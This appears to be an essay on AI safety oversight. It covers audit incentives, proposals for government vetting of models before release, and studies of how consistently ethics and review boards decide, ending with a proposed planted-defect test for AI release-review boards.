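The benefit gives developers a reason to volunteer. Suppose a developer faces a $100 million claim and has a 50 per cent chance of losing. If evidence of a $1 million audit lowers that chance to 40 per cent, the audit saves the developer $10 million on average, ten times its price. A voluntary system may need an incentive of this size.

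The benefit could also protect a careless company. A $300,000 audit that found nothing because it examined very little would save the same $10 million if the court treated all audits alike. Developers would then have a good reason to buy the shallowest audit that qualified. The law's wording allows a court to give such an audit little weight, but a judge or jury may find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a poor one.

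An audit can also hurt the company that paid for it, since a finding the company ignored would help an injured person's case against the company. This is fair, but it may tempt a company to keep awkward subjects out of the audit.

The legal benefit of an audit should depend on whether it covered the safeguard that failed, whether the auditor saw what they asked for, and whether the company fixed the problems found on time. AB 1405, which makes auditors report their scope and any gaps, will help courts judge the first two. A company that bought a narrow audit would get no credit for the parts the audit left out.

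The FRONTIER Act would instead bar lawsuits against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might turn down the work, since one claim could bankrupt it. But nobody could sue over such a catastrophe if the verifier had merely been careless, so the government would have to be willing to revoke a careless verifier's licence.

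### Should a government approve models before release?

In the example, customers used the model for six months before anyone outside the company learned of the missing test. Mandatory vetting would move the outside check ahead of the release.

Sexton argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same for the most powerful AI models. The comparison with cars is slightly inexact, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Developers can now submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but they can stop at any time. Sexton proposes that either CAISI or licensed private verifiers vet the models. He also points out that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model.

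The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November, would require such a decision. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. The agency would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

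The first objection to vetting is delay. Developers release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a medicine. A fixed deadline limits the delay, but whether every model gets a full review then depends on how many reviewers the government has. If they can examine two models a month and developers submit three, a third of the models will reach the public without a full review.

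The government also lacks expertise. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Private verifiers could do some of the work, but Josh Gottheimer, who co-wrote the November bill, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

The most serious objection is that officials could use the power for political ends. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and reported it to officials who had not taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. Sexton notes that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, although it had similar capabilities, and later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why. A vetting law could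 give officials another way to punish a company they disliked.

But the Fable 5 order also shows that the government can already block a model without a vetting law, and with few rules to restrain it. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need written reasons, which a court could examine. The Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, could still act without the agreement of the department's head of AI security.

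Narrower vetting would avoid much of the trouble. Before each release, an agency could check that the developer had run every test its framework required, that the review board had seen the results and approved the release, and that the approved version was the one going to customers. This would take days and need few specialists, and the yes-or-no answers would leave officials little room for favouritism. The agency would examine the model itself only if the test results crossed a danger threshold set in advance. The basic check would have delayed the 1 March release until the developer ran the missing test, but a dangerous model could still pass if the developer ran every test and the board misjudged the results.

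## Testing whether accredited reviews agree

An accreditor can confirm that two review boards follow the same procedure without learning whether they would reach the same decision about a model, or the right one. Suppose two accredited boards receive identical files on a new model, and both have a quorum, read the evidence ten days ahead and record every vote. One might still approve the model while the other refuses it, or both might approve it because neither noticed that staff had run the safety tests on an older version.

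Whether a shared procedure leads to consistent decisions, or to good ones, needs separate evidence, and nearly all of that evidence comes from medicine.

### One study, dozens of review boards

A medical study that runs at many hospitals has often needed approval from a separate review board at each one. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes one such study at 43 clinics, all run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study only observed patients' care. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quicker "expedited" review, 31 reviewed it at a full board meeting, and one refused it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

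In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) found milder differences between boards reviewing a hospital improvement study at 14 sites. Twelve boards gave it an expedited review and two reviewed it at a full meeting. Eleven of the sites required documented consent.

These were real decisions, so nobody was changing their behaviour for a test. But boards can have good local reasons to differ, and a single study can't show how often they disagree in general.

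Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2007) had three British research ethics committees independently review each of 18 applications. The committees agreed on 11 and disagreed on seven. Their kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.286. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.06 to 0.73, so the true level could be anything from no better than chance to fairly strong agreement. The researchers picked the applications deliberately, so seven in 18 may not be the usual rate of disagreement.

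Committees that approve animal experiments did worse. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, took three recent research plans from each of 50 randomly chosen committees and had another committee review each plan. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. The second committees tended to be harsher, but this explained only part of the disagreement. The quality of the plans may explain some of the rest, since reviewers found 61 per cent of the 150 plans hard to understand, badly designed or unconvincing about the animals used. An AI review board has the same problem when it receives a muddled safety case.

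### Shared rules in England

The Health Research Authority oversees 67 research ethics committees in England, which share operating procedures and a template for minutes. It sometimes sends the same application to many committees and compares their minutes. This is close to testing boards that an accreditor has already brought up to a common standard.

*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises. One concerned a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. Nine of the 15 committees gave a provisional opinion, which lets researchers answer questions before a final decision, and six refused approval. The other concerned a box meant to make it safer for babies to sleep beside their parents. Fifteen of the 20 committees gave a provisional opinion and five refused approval.

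The committees' reasons varied even more. They raised 130 different points about the herbal medicine trial, and only eight of these came up at more than half the committees. Some minutes recorded similar discussions but different decisions, with no clear explanation.

Both exercises were artificial. Committees couldn't question the researchers, which may have led to more refusals. They also knew the file was an exercise, and some seem to have responded by raising a great many points and others very few.

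Gale, Hyde and Modi avoided both problems in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016). They sent 12 committees the same application for a real trial, without telling the members that others had received it, and answered the committees' questions. The trial compared two ways of feeding premature babies around the time of a blood transfusion, and would enrol every eligible baby unless a parent opted out. Nine committees approved it, and the other three refused because they considered opt-out consent invalid. Only 27 of the 88 committees invited had agreed to take part in such an exercise, and volunteers may not be typical.

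In each of the three English cases, between a quarter and two-fifths of the committees refused an application that the rest were willing to approve or consider further. Shared rules and templates had not removed the disagreement. But all three refusals in the feeding trial depended on one question of principle, which the Authority could settle by issuing guidance. The disagreements over herbal medicine had no single cause, so they would be harder to fix.

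### The covert test

None of those applications had an agreed right answer. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, created a file that no board should have approved. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009) describes what happened.

Investigators made up a medical device for surgeons to place in women after an operation. Its specifications were false, its manufacturer's only address was a mailbox, and the researcher's CV and medical licence were forged. The investigators sent three commercial review boards a plan to test the device in humans.

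One board, which Medical Device Daily identified as Coast IRB, asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the trial unanimously. It described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". It had accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, which a search of a public database would have exposed. A member of another board called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". That board and the third asked for evidence that the investigators couldn't produce, such as the results of supposed animal tests.

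A covert test can prove that a dangerous proposal can get past a working board, but the GAO's test can't show how often this happens, because the GAO tried only three boards and chose ones with light initial paperwork. Even if the three had been picked at random, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. On that point they agreed completely, and all of them were wrong.

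The investigators also registered a fake review board with the Department of Health and Human Services. They advertised it as "HHS approved", and a real company sent it a research plan involving surgery. The department had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and applications a month, and did not check whether the information in them was true. California's register of AI auditors could similarly make unqualified firms look credible.

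### Does accreditation improve decisions or results?

A direct test would send the same files to boards before and after AAHRPP accredited their programmes, and to similar boards that never applied. There is little public evidence of this kind, although *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* counted 61 papers on variation between boards. Comparing accredited and unaccredited programmes at one point in time would provide weaker evidence, because well-run institutions may be more likely to apply.

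Research on hospitals has the same difficulty, but there is much more of it. A 2018 BMJ study by Miranda Lam and colleagues covered more than four million older patients at 4,400 American hospitals. Private organisations had accredited 3,337 of these, and state inspectors had reviewed the other 1,063. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold. For common operations, the figure was 2.4 per cent in both groups. The readmission rate for medical patients was slightly lower at accredited hospitals, at 22.4 per cent against 23.2 per cent.

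The BMJ study suggests that patients gained little when a hospital chose private accreditation over a state review. It doesn't show that inspection is useless, because it compared two kinds of inspection.

Other studies are more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviewed 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none found harm overall. But many studies of accreditation can't separate its effect from other changes. For example, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell at South Korean hospitals after accreditation, although they might have fallen anyway as treatment improved.

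Random assignment solves this problem, but few researchers have used it. In a trial published in 2003, ten public hospitals in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal went through an accreditation programme and ten did not. Compliance with the accreditor's standards rose from 38 to 76 per cent in the first group and barely changed in the second. The programme had little or no effect on most of the separate measures of care quality. The hospitals may have needed longer to turn new procedures into better care, but the trial is good evidence that accreditation can change procedure quickly without changing results as quickly.

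### Calculating agreement

Suppose two AI review boards judge the same 100 case files:

| | Board B approves | Board B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Board A approves | 70 | 10 |
| Board A refuses | 10 | 10 |

The two boards agree on 80 of the 100 files, so their raw agreement is 80 per cent. But each board approves 80 per cent of the files. If they approved files at random at that rate, they would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and both refuse 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, for a chance agreement of 68 per cent.

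Cohen's kappa, the usual version of the measure for two reviewers, compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The boards' level of agreement is three-eighths (0.375) of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With 100 files, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.15 to 0.60.

Reviewers in two studies can agree at similar rates but differ widely in how much they agree beyond chance, which kappa measures. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts judged whether the actions of AI systems operating a phone were safe, unsafe or merely botched, and agreed about 85 per cent of the time, with a kappa of about 0.75. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether criticisms of research papers were correct, and agreed 86 per cent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.28. Reviewers who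 call nearly everything correct will agree often, whether or not they have read it carefully, and so will review boards that approve nearly every model.

Kappa can mislead as well, because it depends on the mix of files. If the two boards had both approved 40 files, both refused 40 and disagreed on the other 20, with each board approving 10 of those, their raw agreement would still be 80 per cent but kappa would be 0.60. An accreditor should therefore compare kappas only for boards that judged the same set of files.

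It should also publish the full table. If Board A had approved all 20 disputed files and Board B had refused them all, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.41, even though Board A would be more lenient.

### Agreement among people who assess AI

No public study appears to have tested whether AI developers' review boards reach the same decision on the same evidence. The closest research deals with smaller judgements.

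In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60 per cent of the controls and differed by more than one point on only one. Most disagreements arose when documents described a control but nothing else showed that anyone enforced it. A stricter rule about evidence could settle many of these disagreements.

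Reviewers may find it harder to agree about harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use shared instructions to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

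Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not just because they made mistakes. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Better instructions would not have removed those differences. Members of an AI review board could likewise read a safety case correctly and still disagree about how much risk a useful model justifies.

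### A case-file test for AI review boards

An accreditor could adapt the English exercises to AI. The test might work as follows:

1. Files: The accreditor takes records of past release decisions from several developers, removes trade secrets and changes identifying details. Each file contains test results, a safety case and a list of tests that staff did not run.
2. Planted defects: Specialists add faults to some files. For example, testers might have given a model too little time to complete a hacking task, or a monitoring figure might leave out every conversation that wasn't in English. Other files have no planted fault, because a board could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.
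3. Rules: Each board judges the files under a common standard and later judges a sample again under its own company's safety framework. If the boards agree only under the common standard, the frameworks are probably the main source of disagreement.
4. Separate judgement: The boards have no contact with each other. They can ask questions in writing, and the accreditor gives every board that asks the same question the same answer.
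5. Scoring: The accreditor compares the boards' decisions and reasons, counts the planted defects each board found, and counts the sound files it wrongly refused.

A board that finds nine of 12 planted defects scores 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 43 to 95 per cent. If a rival finds 11, the accreditor can't confidently say the rival is better. A board that found 36 of 48 would have the same score but a narrower interval, from roughly 60 to 86 per cent.

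More files give more precise results but take more of reviewers' time. At two hours a file, 100 files would occupy each reviewer for five 40-hour weeks. The accreditor could spread the files over a year, or use fewer files with several defects in each. But defects in the same file provide less information than defects in separate files, because a reviewer who reads that file carelessly may miss them all.

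The accreditor could begin by requiring boards to take the test and explain their mistakes. Accreditation should not depend on a pass mark at first, since nobody knows what score a good board would get.

### Few boards, recognisable files and shared errors

The small number of frontier developers limits how much the accreditor can learn about whether accreditation helps, however many files it writes. Suppose it accredited three of the six White House Accord companies and then tested all six. If accreditation made no difference, the three accredited boards would take the top three places by chance one time in 20, so even this most favourable ranking would be only moderate evidence that accreditation had helped. Testing each board before and after accreditation would be better, although boards might improve just from practice.

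Boards will also recognise the test files, because they know their own company's models, and some may read them more carefully than real ones. Even in Gale and colleagues' covert exercise, administrators at four of the 12 committees noticed that other committees had received the same application, and the organisers had to ask them to keep quiet.

A developer's internal auditors could avoid this problem by planting a fault in a real file, with the independent directors' permission. They would reveal the fault as soon as the board voted and correct the file before anyone could release the model. This would test the board's ordinary habits, but it couldn't show whether two companies' boards agree, because each would be reading about a different model. Auditors should do this rarely, since reviewers who suspect tricks may stop trusting the staff who prepare their evidence.

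Some files will have no agreed answer, because experts differ over how much risk is acceptable. The accreditor should ask several outside experts to judge each file independently, and score a board's final decision only on files where the experts agree. The disputed files are still useful for finding questions that a standard-setter should settle, such as opt-out consent in the case of the English committees.

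Shared errors are the most serious limit on any measure of agreement. Suppose two boards each miss three of the 12 defects. If their misses were random and independent, they would miss the same three only once in 220 tests on average. If they do miss the same three, their agreement on the defects is perfect and kappa is 1. Those three defects may be unusually hard to find, or the boards may have the same blind spot.

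Accreditation could make review boards more likely to overlook the same problems, because they may take the same training course, hire the same consultants and use the same AI model to summarise evidence. They would then agree more often without making better decisions. An accreditor could guard against this by changing the defects planted in test cases every year and having people who did not design the training write some of them.
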